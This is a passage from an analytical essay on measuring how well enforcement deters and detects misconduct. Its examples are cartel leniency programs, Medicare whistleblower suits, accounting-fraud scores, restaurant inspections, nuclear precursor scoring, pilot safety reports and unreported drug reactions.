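These multipliers would be right if every kind of cartel were equally likely to be deterred or detected. Davies and Ormosi test this by comparing the overcharges of 1,145 illegal cartels with those of 359 cartels from times and places where price-fixing was legal. Very mild and very harmful cartels make up a smaller share of the illegal group than of the legal one. Since the authorities are probably at least as good at detecting harmful cartels as mild ones, the missing harmful ones were probably deterred. This matters a lot for total harm, because cartels that overcharged by more than 34% made up 35% of the sample but did 78% of the harm.

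Davies and Ormosi then ran 10,000 simulations with different values for deterrence and detection. On average, $1 of detected harm implied about $9.50 of deterred harm and $3.10 of undetected harm. In the middle 90% of the simulations, deterred harm ranged from $2.20 to $24.10 and undetected harm from $2.20 to $4.90. They use the two ends of the range to describe a poor competition authority and a good one. The table divides up each $100 of potential harm.

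| | Poor authority | Average | Good authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterred | $38.40 | $69.40 | $83.40 |
| Detected | $17.10 | $7.30 | $3.50 |
| Undetected | $44.50 | $23.30 | $13.10 |

The poor authority detects almost five times as much harm as the good one, because it deters so little.

The framework is useful, but its numbers do not measure deterrence. Davies and Ormosi had almost no evidence about d, so they let it take any value between 0 and 100%, with values near 50% the most likely. A value of 50% is consistent with a British survey in which lawyers and economists guessed that the law deters five cartels for each one detected. In a larger survey, the number was 28, which would make d about 85% if the authority detects a fifth of the cartels that form. If d were only 10%, deterrence would prevent about half as much harm as detection uncovers. Their finding that undetected harm is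 at least twice detected harm also follows almost directly from their assumption that authorities detect no more than a third of the harm.

### More cases at first, fewer later

Better detection and better deterrence should affect the number of cases at different times. When a leniency program makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries rise at once, because the cartels already exist. Deterrence lowers discoveries gradually, by reducing the number of new cartels. In the model in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009), a program that improves both should therefore produce a jump in discoveries, followed by a fall below the old level.

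The fall has to go below the old level because better detection alone also produces a jump and a partial fall. Suppose n cartels form each year, and each year the authority discovers a share ρ of existing cartels while another share λ collapse unnoticed. Once the number of cartels has settled down, the authority makes

discoveries per year = n × ρ ÷ (ρ + λ)

If n stays the same, the number of discoveries rises whenever ρ does. After a rise in ρ, discoveries can therefore fall below their original level only if n falls, meaning that fewer new cartels form.

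In a simplified example, each year 30 cartels form, the authority discovers 10% of existing cartels, and another 20% collapse unnoticed. There are 100 cartels at any time and 10 discoveries a year. A leniency program then doubles the discovery rate to 20%. In the first column below, the program deters nobody. In the second, it cuts the number of new cartels from 30 a year to 12. In the third, it deters nobody, and the discovery rate doubles for one year and then drops to 5%, perhaps because the authority has moved staff to other work.

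| Discoveries | Better detection only | Better detection and deterrence | One good year, then worse detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Year 3 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Year 5 | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Long run | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Cartels operating in the long run | 75 | 30 | 120 |

The second column has the pattern Miller's model predicts. In this example, the number of new cartels would have to fall by more than a third before discoveries dropped below 10 a year. A program that deterred a fifth of cartels would be worthwhile but would fail the test.

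Miller applied the model to every indictment and similar charge that the Justice Department issued against cartels from 1985 to 2005. This period spans the 1993 redesign of the leniency program, which made full amnesty automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation had begun, as Sauvagnat (2010) explains in *Prosecution and Leniency Programs*. Previously, a firm that confessed could only hope for leniency. Miller's statistical tests were consistent with the program having improved both detection and deterrence.

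This is better evidence than a rising or falling case count, because the sequence matches the one the theory predicts. But the third column of the table also has a jump followed by a fall below the old level, even though it ends with four times as many cartels as the second. Something like this could have happened in the 1990s. The new program helped the Justice Department break up some very large international cartels, including one in vitamins, and these cases could have taken staff away from smaller ones. In Harrington and Chang's model, confessions can weaken ordinary enforcement in much the same way. Cartels may also have become better at hiding.

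Even if deterrence improved, the leniency program might not have been the cause. Sauvagnat notes that Congress raised the maximum fine for a company from $1 million to $10 million in 1990. If the higher fine discouraged new cartels, discoveries might not have fallen much until after 1993, because cartels often last for years before anyone finds them. The Justice Department also began a separate leniency program for individuals in 1994.

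Data from a second country whose program started on a different date would help separate deterrence from detection, but the evidence from Europe is mixed. Sauvagnat reports that a study by Brenner found no clear deterrent effect from the European Commission's first leniency program, which began in 1996. That program didn't promise full immunity to the first firm to confess, so a weaker effect would make sense.

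### Why success could make discovered cartels last longer

A companion test uses how long discovered cartels had lasted. It comes from an earlier model by Harrington and Chang, which Zhou (2011) adapts in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*. Each firm in a cartel compares the quick profit from undercutting the others with the long-run profit from keeping prices high. Cartels are fragile in industries where the two are nearly equal. If the authority gets better at detecting cartels, the long-run profit is worth less and the fragile cartels break up immediately.

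The cartels that survive a new program are the sturdier ones, so the average duration of discovered cartels rises at first. Later, the higher risk of detection shortens these cartels too, and the average falls. Suppose the authority usually discovers equal numbers of two-year and eight-year cartels, for an average of five years. If a new program eliminates the two-year cartels, the average rises to eight. If the remaining cartels then last only six years, the average falls to six, still above the original five. Under the theory, then, the average should fall from its temporary peak, but not necessarily below its original level.

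The duration method described two sections earlier would be misleading in the first stage. Under that method, longer durations are a sign of poor detection, but in this stage they rise because detection has improved.

Zhou tested the prediction on 126 cartels that the European Commission discovered between December 1985 and December 2011. In February 2002 the Commission began to guarantee immunity to the first firm that reported a cartel it wasn't already investigating. The durations of discovered cartels rose immediately afterwards by a large and statistically significant amount. Brenner and De had each found no support for the theory in European data. Zhou argues that they mixed up the short-run and long-run effects. De didn't separate the two, and Brenner counted the first three years as the short run. Zhou instead separates cartels that began before the program, which can show only the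 short-run effect, from those that began after it.

This correction is sensible, but it leaves very little European evidence about deterrence because only five of the cartels formed after the program began. Zhou therefore added American cases, including 40 cartels that formed after the 1993 redesign, and concluded that the combined pattern is consistent with improved detection followed by improved deterrence.

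The later fall in durations could also be an artifact of the data's end date. A European cartel that formed after February 2002 and was in the data by December 2011 can't have lasted ten years, whereas older cartels could have lasted for decades. Unless the statistical model fully corrects for this, newer cartels will look short-lived even if the program did nothing. The earlier rise could come from better evidence about when cartels began. A firm that confesses can hand over documents from the cartel's first meetings, which would make the recorded duration longer even if the actual duration hadn't changed.

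Zhou also assumes that the authorities are equally likely to detect every cartel. If some are easier to detect than others, a program that changed which ones were easiest could change the average duration without deterring anyone.

### Following the money in Medicare

Case counts and durations both depend on what the authorities discover, but Medicare's payment records cover every bill it pays, including fraudulent ones that no one detects. Leder-Luis used these records to measure how spending on a type of billing changed after whistleblowers sued over it. If hospitals stop billing for something because they fear a lawsuit, spending on it falls even if no one ever sues them.

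It is hard to know what Medicare would have spent without the lawsuits. Leder-Luis estimated this with synthetic controls, a method that combines several comparison procedures into one. Suppose spending on a suspicious procedure was $10 million, $20 million and $40 million in the three years before a lawsuit. Over the same years, spending was $5 million, $10 million and $20 million on procedure A, and $15 million, $30 million and $60 million on procedure B. The average of A and B matches the suspicious procedure exactly. If spending then rises to $30 million on A and $90 million on B, their average of $60 million is the estimate of what Medicare would have spent on the suspicious procedure without the lawsuit. If Medicare actually spent $25 million, the lawsuit saved $35 million that year.

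Fraudulent billing often grows so fast that nothing else in the same years resembles it. Leder-Luis therefore also allowed comparisons from other years. If spending on some other procedure went from $10 million to $20 million to $40 million several years later and then reached $60 million, that later rise can stand in for what would have happened here. For each comparison, a computer first finds the shift in time that gives the best match before the lawsuit. It then chooses how much weight each comparison should get. The predicted spending in month t is

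Ŝ(t) = Σ wⱼ × Sⱼ(t + kⱼ)

where Sⱼ is spending on comparison j, wⱼ is its weight and kⱼ is its time shift. The saving is the predicted spending minus the actual spending, added up over the five years after the first lawsuit. Savings in later years count for less, at a discount rate of 10% a year.

Leder-Luis applied this to four groups of lawsuits:

- Medicare pays hospitals extra for "outliers", patients who are unusually expensive to treat. Whistleblowers alleged that hospitals had manipulated their cost figures to collect more of these payments.
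- The maker of Botox allegedly promoted it for headaches before regulators had approved that use, and told doctors how to disguise the bills.
- Hospitals allegedly kept patients overnight for kyphoplasty, a spine procedure that is safe without a hospital stay. Medicare paid $6,000–11,000 for the procedure with a stay and $500–2,000 without one.
- Hospitals allegedly admitted emergency patients who needed only observation or outpatient care.

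| | Settlements | Saved in five years | Saved per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier payments | $923 million | $17.46 billion | $18.90 |
| Botox | $600 million | –$0.04 billion | –$0.07 |
| Kyphoplasty | $214 million | $0.28 billion | $1.30 |
| Unnecessary admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion | $7.10 |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion | $9.90 |

The lawsuits saved almost ten times what they recovered. Leder-Luis also gives a ratio of 6.8, the unweighted average of the four ratios in the last column. It is lower than the overall ratio because the overall ratio gives the most weight to the outlier cases, which had both the largest settlements and the highest ratio.

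Neither summary shows how much the savings depend on the outlier cases, which account for 92% of the total. The other three groups together saved about $1.5 billion on settlements of just under $1 billion. That return of roughly $1.50 per dollar is still good, but much less remarkable.

The Botox and kyphoplasty results show the value of measuring spending instead of assuming that a successful lawsuit prevents future losses. Regulators approved Botox for migraines about two months after the settlement, so doctors could continue much of the use challenged in the lawsuit. Kyphoplasty lawsuits reduced spending on short hospital stays by $539 million, but spending on outpatient spine procedures rose by $258 million. Counting only the reduction would have nearly doubled the estimated savings.

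### How far to trust the $18.9 billion

Leder-Luis checked the total in several ways. Using no comparison group and assuming that spending would have kept rising in a straight line gave savings of $13.7 billion. Assuming that spending wouldn't have risen at all gave $5.56 billion, still almost three times the settlements. Removing changes that affected all kinds of spending in the same month raised the total to $27.6 billion. The savings are large under every assumption Leder-Luis tried, but the highest estimate is about five times the lowest.

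In *Privatizing Law Enforcement* on Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok is less enthusiastic about borrowing comparisons from other years, because it adds another free parameter, the time shift kⱼ. Letting a computer slide each series backwards and forwards gives it many more chances to find a good match by luck, and a lucky match is of little use for predicting the future. Tabarrok still accepts the conclusion because the gains are so large compared with the costs.

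The worry matters little for most of the money. In the outlier cases, the most heavily weighted series was Medicare's extra payments to hospitals with many poor patients, which the algorithm shifted by only one month. An ordinary synthetic control would probably have given a similar answer.

A more serious problem with the outlier cases is that fear of lawsuits may not have caused the fall. Leder-Luis says the formula that hospitals exploited was in use before 2004, and the first lawsuit came in November 2002. Medicare's rules therefore seem to have changed early in the five-year period, and a better formula would have stopped the manipulation even at hospitals that had never heard of the lawsuits. If the whistleblowers' evidence led Medicare to fix the formula, they deserve credit for the resulting savings, but those savings did not come from deterrence. If Medicare was about to fix it anyway,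 much of the $17.46 billion would have been saved without them.

Leder-Luis also tested whether results this large could arise by chance, by treating each comparison series as if it had been the target of a lawsuit and calculating its false "savings". In the kyphoplasty cases, the real reduction in hospital spending was larger than 26 of the 30 false ones. In the outlier cases it was larger than all of them, but this may be weaker evidence than it seems, because Leder-Luis names only five comparison series for those cases. If there were no others, the real series would rank first by chance one time in six.

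Several of the comparisons later turned out to involve fraud as well. This is partly reassuring, since a growing fraud is probably the best guide to how another growing fraud would have continued. But hospitals that lost income from one kind of billing might have made it up with another. If that other kind was in the comparison group, the predicted spending would be too high, and so would the estimated savings.

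The method was probably most convincing for unnecessary admissions, where Leder-Luis could compare the hospitals that whistleblowers had sued with random groups of other hospitals in states where nobody had been sued. For the five largest of the seven defendants, hospital spending fell more than in at least 93 of 100 comparison groups.

The four groups of Medicare cases that Leder-Luis studied can't represent all whistleblower lawsuits. Leder-Luis sorted press releases into 54 groups with similar allegations and chose the four with settlements above $100 million that could be traced in the payment records. All four were successful, and they account for about 7% of the money from health care whistleblower settlements. Multiplying the other 93% by 6.8 or 9.9 would be a mistake, because smaller frauds may have been local or already finished.

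The $18.9 billion also does not measure the value of the False Claims Act as a whole. It could understate that value because it leaves out general deterrence, or overstate it because the government might have brought some of the cases itself.

### Do companies' accounts look more honest?

Accounting fraud has no equivalent of Medicare's payment records, so Berger and Lee used the F-score, a formula that estimates how likely a company is to be misstating its accounts. Chicago Booth explains that it uses business performance, outside financing and the quality of accruals, which are amounts a company records before the cash changes hands. Like the scores Dyck and colleagues used to compare Arthur Andersen's clients with other firms, the F-score doesn't depend on whether the authorities investigate the company.

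The researchers also needed companies that became subject to a reward law at different times. Some American states have their own False Claims Acts, several of which cover financial fraud. State pension funds own shares in many companies, so a company that lies to its shareholders may be defrauding a state government. An employee who exposes the lie can claim a reward under that state's law, even if the company is based elsewhere. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws broad enough to cover such fraud. Another 11 states had laws covering only Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and 22 had none.

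A company therefore became newly exposed when a state whose fund owned its shares passed a broad law, or when a fund in a state with such a law bought its shares. The effect is the difference between two changes:

effect = change in exposed companies' scores − change in other companies' scores

Suppose the estimated probability of misstatement falls from 4.00% to 3.84% at newly exposed companies and rises from 4.00% to 4.30% at the others. The effect is −0.16 − 0.30 = −0.46 percentage points, or 11.5% of the initial 4.00%. Most of this effect comes from the 0.30-point rise at the other companies, which the exposed companies avoided.

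Berger and Lee found that the probability of fraud fell by 11.5% after companies became exposed to a broad state law. It fell more where the law offered whistleblowers more money, as one would expect if the rewards caused the decline.

They then used the same laws to create the comparison group that the SEC's reward program lacked. Companies already exposed to a state law should have had less reason to change when the program began. After it began, the probability of fraud fell by 12–22% at newly exposed companies relative to the others, depending on the statistical model. If the program also improved behavior at companies already exposed to a state law, the full effect would be larger. But the comparison covers 2008 to 2014, and companies that state pension funds don't own may have recovered differently from the financial crisis.

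### A fraud score made from frauds that were caught

The main weakness of the F-score is that its inventors built it from features that distinguished the accounts of companies that had been caught from those of other companies. The score may therefore recognize the kinds of fraud that authorities detect better than the kinds they miss, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to know about.

Lee (2017), in *Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud*, an earlier version of the research, argues that a lower score can indicate less fraud even if the score measures only the probability that a company commits fraud and gets caught. Prevalence is this probability divided by the detection likelihood, which whistleblower laws should raise, or at least not lower. If the probability falls and the detection likelihood doesn't, prevalence must fall by at least the same proportion. For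 example, if 3.4% of companies commit fraud and get caught, and the detection likelihood is one-third, then 10.2% commit fraud. If the 3.4% falls by 11.5%, to about 3.0%, prevalence falls to 9.0%. If the detection likelihood also rises to 40%, prevalence falls to 7.5%.

The reply doesn't work well because the score comes from a fixed formula based on old cases, not an up-to-date count of fraud that gets caught. A lower score only means that a company's accounts look less like those of companies caught in the past. Honest accounting would lower the score, but so would a new kind of manipulation that the formula doesn't recognize, or a manager who takes fewer business risks. The formula also misses about 30% of the companies known to have misstated their accounts.

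Lee's other checks are more persuasive. Laws that covered only Medicaid had no effect on the scores of companies whose shares those states' pension funds held. If pension funds tended to pick companies that were becoming more honest, those scores should have fallen too. Where scores did fall, the fall came mainly from the parts that concern revenue and accruals, and revenue is where companies most often misstate their accounts. Lee also compares each company with itself over time, which removes any error in a company's score that stays the same from year to year.

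Some of the other results are less helpful. The size of a state's holding made no difference, although managers would presumably be more aware of a fund that owned a lot of their shares. Lee also found that audit fees fell by 5% after exposure to a state law, perhaps because companies had tightened their controls and left auditors with less to do. According to Chicago Booth, fees didn't change significantly in the later work on the SEC program. In the earlier version, the estimated fall in the probability of fraud was 7% instead of 11.5%, so the estimate depends noticeably on the details of the analysis.

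Berger and Lee also estimate the SEC program's practical effect by applying 17%, the middle of their range for the program, to a draft estimate by Dyck and colleagues that 11.2% of large companies were committing fraud. The program would then prevent fraud at about 1.9% of large companies and save shareholders 0.29% of the stock market's value each year. With American companies worth $16 trillion, as in 2004, that is about $46 billion a year.

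Even a tenth of that would pay for a very expensive program. But the calculation assumes that a 17% lower score means 17% fewer frauds, which nobody has shown. The study is good evidence that reward laws changed how companies keep their accounts, probably for the better, but much weaker evidence of how many frauds the laws prevented.

### What happened when surprise inspections came back

Food inspections in Maricopa County, Arizona, provide the clearest separation of deterrence from detection. Inspectors normally arrive without warning. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, they began inspecting hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call, but still visited most restaurants in person. The calls had to be scheduled, so kitchens knew when to clean up. Surprise visits later resumed without a public announcement.

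Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, compared 619 kitchens that had switched to video inspections with 13,660 that hadn't. Inspectors found 39% fewer violations by video than they had on earlier surprise visits. That drop could mean that kitchens were cleaner or that inspectors were missing more. But on the first surprise visit after the video inspections ended, inspectors found 25% more violations than before the pandemic.

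That first visit isolates deterrence because the inspectors could see everything again, while the kitchens were still behaving as if they would get a warning. Let V₀ be the number of violations before the change, V₁ the number when surprise visits came back, and q the share that an inspector finds in person. Then

violations found on the first visit back ÷ violations found before = V₁q ÷ V₀q = V₁ ÷ V₀ = 1.25

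The detection rate cancels out, so Makofske can estimate the change in violations without knowing how many violations the inspectors miss. The Florida study of handheld computers isolated detection instead.

Makofske also showed that kitchens used the warning to hide problems. Inspectors test for five kinds of violation, such as food kept at the wrong temperature, with a thermometer or a paper strip, and these tests work just as well on a video call. Inspectors found 53% fewer of these violations by video, and the number went back to normal once visits were unannounced again. The kitchens had evidently fixed the problems just before each call and then let them return.

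Another possible explanation for the 25% increase is that inspectors looked harder after a long absence. In Jin and Lee's data, inspectors new to a restaurant found 13–18% more violations, so this could account for a good part of the increase. It also fits the finding that tested violations didn't rise significantly above their old level in the later surprise visits, since a thermometer reading doesn't depend on how hard the inspector looks. The 25% increase shrank to about 15% when Makofske gave minor violations less weight.

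In Maricopa County, the people in charge of a kitchen can decide at the start of an inspection whether to receive a public grade. At the first surprise inspection after visits resumed, the weighted number of violations was 43% higher than before the pandemic in kitchens that declined a grade, but had hardly changed in those that accepted one. The people who declined seem to have known that their kitchens weren't ready. This suggests that deterrence had weakened, since it is hard to explain if inspectors were only looking harder.

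The effect also differed greatly between kitchens. Among higher-risk kitchens with the worst records in 2018, weighted violations rose by about 45%, while kitchens with perfect records barely changed. If companies vary in the same way, a whistleblower program might deter a lot of misconduct at the worst firms and none at firms that were already careful, a difference that an evaluator who reported only the average would miss.

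More detection doesn't always deter misconduct, even when the people under inspection notice it. Makofske describes an experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2018) in which officials inspected a group of Indian factories twice as often as usual. The people running the factories noticed the extra inspections, and inspectors cited the factories for more violations, but average emissions didn't fall.

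## How nuclear power, aviation and medicine measure safety reporting

Restaurant violations and Medicare bills are common enough to count. Reactor meltdowns and plane crashes are so rare that an evaluator could wait decades and still not know whether a safety program was working. If disasters happen at random, at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of having none in T years is

P(no disaster) = e^(−λT)

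If disasters occur once every ten years on average (λ = 0.1 per year), the chance of a decade without one is e^(−1), or 37%. If a program halves the rate, that chance rises to e^(−0.5), or 61%, which is only 1.65 times as high. Someone who initially gave the program a 50% chance of working should raise that to 62% after a decade without a disaster.

An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level would need about 200 years of records, even if the old rate were known exactly. Two years of records from 100 similar plants would be enough, but only because 100 plants with that old rate would have had ten disasters a year between them before the improvement.

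Nuclear power, aviation and medicine have all looked for something to count that is more common than accidents. Nuclear regulators have an agreed risk model for scoring events that did no harm. Aviation has millions of similar flights, so even incidents that are rare on any one flight happen often. Hospitals keep patient records whether or not anyone reports a mistake, so researchers can check the reports against them.

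### Scoring near-accidents at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has looked since 1979 for precursors to core damage, an accident in which a reactor's fuel overheats. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the procedure. Companies must report certain events at their plants, and NRC staff screen each report for signs of danger. For the more worrying events, staff usually enter what went wrong into a computer model of that plant and calculate the chance that everything else needed for core damage would also have gone wrong.

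Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid. It has two backup generators, each with a 2% chance of failing, and a steam-driven cooling pump with a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent and the core overheats only when all three fail, then

chance of core damage = 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 4 × 10⁻⁶

or one in 250,000. This is the conditional core damage probability, meaning the chance of core damage given what has already happened. If one generator had been out for repairs that day, it would have been 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 5,000, which is fifty times as high. Real models add up many such sequences and allow for a single cause, such as a flood, that disables several machines at once.

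Sometimes equipment is broken but no emergency occurs. The score is then the extra risk during the time it was broken:

increase in probability = (yearly risk with the fault − yearly risk without it) × years the fault lasted

In 2024, a relief valve that had not worked for a year at the South Texas Project nuclear plant received a preliminary risk score of 3 × 10⁻⁶. If a worker had reported the valve after six months and the company had fixed it, the plant would have avoided about half of that risk. This is a rare case where an evaluator could quantify the value of a report about harm that never happened.

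An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. It is "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 165 event reports for 2024. NRC staff screened out 141 and analyzed the other 24, of which nine were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding. In one of the ten, South Texas Unit 1 lost outside power on July 24 and shut down automatically, and its backup generators and cooling pumps started. The NRC scored this event at 4 × 10⁻⁶, the same as in the simplified example.

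Hunter counts 74 precursors in the decade to 2024. If a program cut that to 37 in the next decade, chance alone would be very unlikely to explain the drop, whereas the number of meltdowns would probably be zero in both decades.

The scores also don't depend on finding someone to blame. After a backup generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the NRC found no performance deficiency by the company, only a minor maintenance violation that it couldn't directly link to the failure. It still counted the failure as a precursor for both of the plant's reactors, with scores of 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. A list of violations would have included the minor one but not how much the failure raised the risk.

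### How far to trust the scores

A count of precursors can give a poor picture of total risk. Two of the 74 were important precursors, both losses of outside power, and they account for about 65% of the decade's total risk. The NRC therefore also publishes an index that adds up the risk. The index measures total risk better, but it depends on a few rare events. With one important precursor instead of two, the total would have been about a third lower.

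The count also depends on the agency's threshold. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put it out. The reactor shut down, half of its safety equipment lost outside power, and operators had to step in when the water supply didn't adjust automatically. The NRC scored this at 6 × 10⁻⁶, higher than the loss of power at South Texas, but didn't count it as a precursor. For emergencies, the threshold is the plant's own score for a standard loss of cooling water, if that score is above one in a million. Waterford's was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC argues that a higher threshold keeps the analysis focused on the more serious events. That is a sensible use of staff time, but an evaluator would do better to add up every score, including those below the threshold.

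A more basic objection is that the model may be wrong. It can't include failures nobody has thought of, and experience can hardly correct it, because the decade's scores add up to well under 0.01 expected accidents. Even if every score had been ten times too low, there would probably have been no accident. The best reply is that a constant error cancels out when the agency compares one year with another, as it does when auditors miss the same share of violations every year. A shared model also lets engineers argue about a particular assumption, such as how often generators fail, instead of exchanging overall impressions. But the error doesn't cancel out if new technology or aging equipment makes the missing failures more common.

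No group of precursors shows a statistically significant increase, but this doesn't justify Hunter's conclusion that industry and NRC efforts are effective. In a simple comparison of the two halves of the decade, one half would need about 60% more precursors than the other for the difference to be significant. There were 16 precursors involving backup generators in the last three years, which ties the record. A flat trend also doesn't show what would have happened with weaker oversight.

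The program can also score only events that the NRC knows about, so a fault that a company conceals will not appear in the precursor counts unless an inspector finds it or someone reports it. Feinstein's study of nuclear inspections estimated how many violations inspectors miss.

### Allegations from nuclear workers

Workers who don't trust their employer to deal with a safety problem can take it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* records 261 allegations for the year, compared with 268 in 2023. Some came from the public and from companies themselves. The agency confirmed 18% of the allegations about reactors, down from 26% the year before.

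The NRC treats a large number of allegations from one site as a possible warning that workers are afraid to speak up internally. Stubben and Welch found that companies whose internal reporting systems were used more had fewer lawsuits, which seems to suggest that more reports are a good sign. But those employees were reporting within the company, while the NRC's informants have gone to the regulator.

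In 2024 the median plant had 3 allegations from its workers, and the NRC looked more closely at any two-reactor site with more than three times that number. The two sites above that threshold were Saint Lucie in Florida, where allegations had risen from 4 to 20, and Quad Cities in Illinois, where they had risen from 3 to 11.

At Saint Lucie, inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that staff felt free to raise concerns. But a separate team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors, and found that senior managers had created a "chilled work environment" and that most operators would not take nuclear safety concerns to their managers. At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and found no such problem. A high count was therefore a good reason to investigate, but not enough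 to conclude that staff were afraid to raise concerns.

An evaluator could also easily give a program too much credit based on the NRC's later figures. According to NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which covers all sources outside the agency, allegations about Saint Lucie fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025. This drop doesn't prove that the follow-up inspections worked, because allegations about Quad Cities also fell to 3, although the inspectors had found its environment adequate. Sites that attract attention because of an unusually bad year tend to look better the next year anyway.

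Low counts are harder to interpret, and they don't trigger a review. The NRC received one allegation from workers at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire between 2020 and 2024. Workers there may be happy to take problems to their managers, or too frightened to tell anyone. Interviews at a few randomly chosen sites with low counts would help distinguish between these two explanations.

Retaliation is similarly hard to measure from official findings. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not confirmed any of the discrimination complaints it received in 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of those it had closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew the complaint. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that retaliation is rare.

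The NRC publishes much more about its informants' reports than the SEC does. It updates its figures every month on allegations received, still open, confirmed, and confirmed with a regulatory response. Most are available for each plant. It withholds the numbers for smaller companies that handle nuclear materials because those employers could more easily work out who had complained. This is a better compromise than the SEC's decision to stop publishing percentages for its whole program.

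### Confidential reports from pilots

In October 1974 a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later, but only people inside United heard about it. After the crash, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the FAA wanted an independent body with no enforcement role to handle the reports.

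According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the sender for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify anyone, returns the part of the form with the sender's name, which serves as proof of submission, and destroys the original.

The sender also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's license if four conditions hold:

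- The violation was accidental.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

Protecting people from punishment when they report their own mistakes encourages reporting, but it also affects which mistakes they report. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude while a controller is watching has more reason to want that protection than one whose error nobody saw.

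NASA received about 400 aviation safety reports a month in the program's early days and, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*, now generally receives more than 10,000, although flying has not become 25 times as dangerous. Reports fell 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

The FAA warns that the reports should not generally be used to determine "distributions or trends". Some people have never heard of the system, others don't bother to report, and nobody investigates most of the reports. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. NASA attaches a similar warning to its reports about drones, according to Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report*.

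ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) reports that monthly submissions to a smaller program for charter operators fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. It suggests that winter weather and holiday traffic raised the earlier numbers, that safety improved, or that fewer people were taking part. All three explanations are plausible, and it's impossible to tell from the count alone which is right.

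NASA hears only about the aviation near misses that people choose to report, and a program can change the share they report as well as the number that occur. If every near miss left a record, the huge number of flights would make a program's effect easy to measure. Suppose airlines make ten million flights a year and one in 100,000 has a particular kind of near miss. A program that halved those 100 near misses would then produce a clear drop in the records within a year.

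NASA tried to measure how often aviation incidents occur by surveying pilots. Between 2001 and 2004 it asked more than 29,000 pilots how many hours and flights they had flown and how many incidents they had seen. Dividing incidents by flights should give a rate, which voluntary reports alone cannot provide. But *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found deficiencies in the survey's design and advised against using the data for rates or trends. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) was less critical of the design but also found problems with the sampling. A better-designed survey would still be worth trying.

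Voluntary reports give only a lower bound on how often a problem occurs, but doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* quotes the argument that this is often enough to show decision makers that the problem needs attention. If 50 crews independently describe the same confusing taxiway, the airport should look at it, whether the true number of confused crews is 60 or 6,000. A lower bound can help find hazards, but it can't show whether they have become less common. Near misses may also have different causes from crashes, so an airport could eliminate most of its taxiway mix-ups and barely change the risk of a fatal accident.

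By the end of 2023, NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts based on these reports to organizations that could act on them. After an alert about Los Angeles airport, a representative promised to enlarge a painted "X" on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. The share of alerts that led to a repair, and the number of hazards that were new to the people responsible, would measure the system's usefulness more directly than the number of reports.

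### Checking reports against medical records

Medicine has come closest to measuring how much goes unreported. Doctors are supposed to tell regulators when a drug seems to have harmed a patient, but the harm often leaves traces in medical records whether they do or not. Researchers can look for those cases themselves and then calculate

share unreported = harmful reactions found but not reported ÷ all harmful reactions found

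Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected estimates of the share of adverse drug reactions that go unreported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarizes their results, which came from 37 studies in 12 countries. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half ran from 82% to 98%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

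Because reporting rates vary so widely, multiplying reports by a standard factor can be misleading. For example, 100 reports imply about 560 reactions if doctors report 18% of them, but 5,000 if they report 2%.

Even very severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition, usually caused by a drug, in which large areas of skin peel away. The national monitoring program received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years. But low reporting isn't inevitable, as staff at one Australian center had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

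Health professionals often don't report drug reactions even when the law requires it. Swiss law requires them to report serious reactions, including those that put someone in the hospital. According to *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, earlier studies found that they reported only 3–12% of such admissions. The Swiss researchers looked for unreported cases using the diagnosis codes that hospitals already record, a method that would also let regulators regularly check how complete the reports are.

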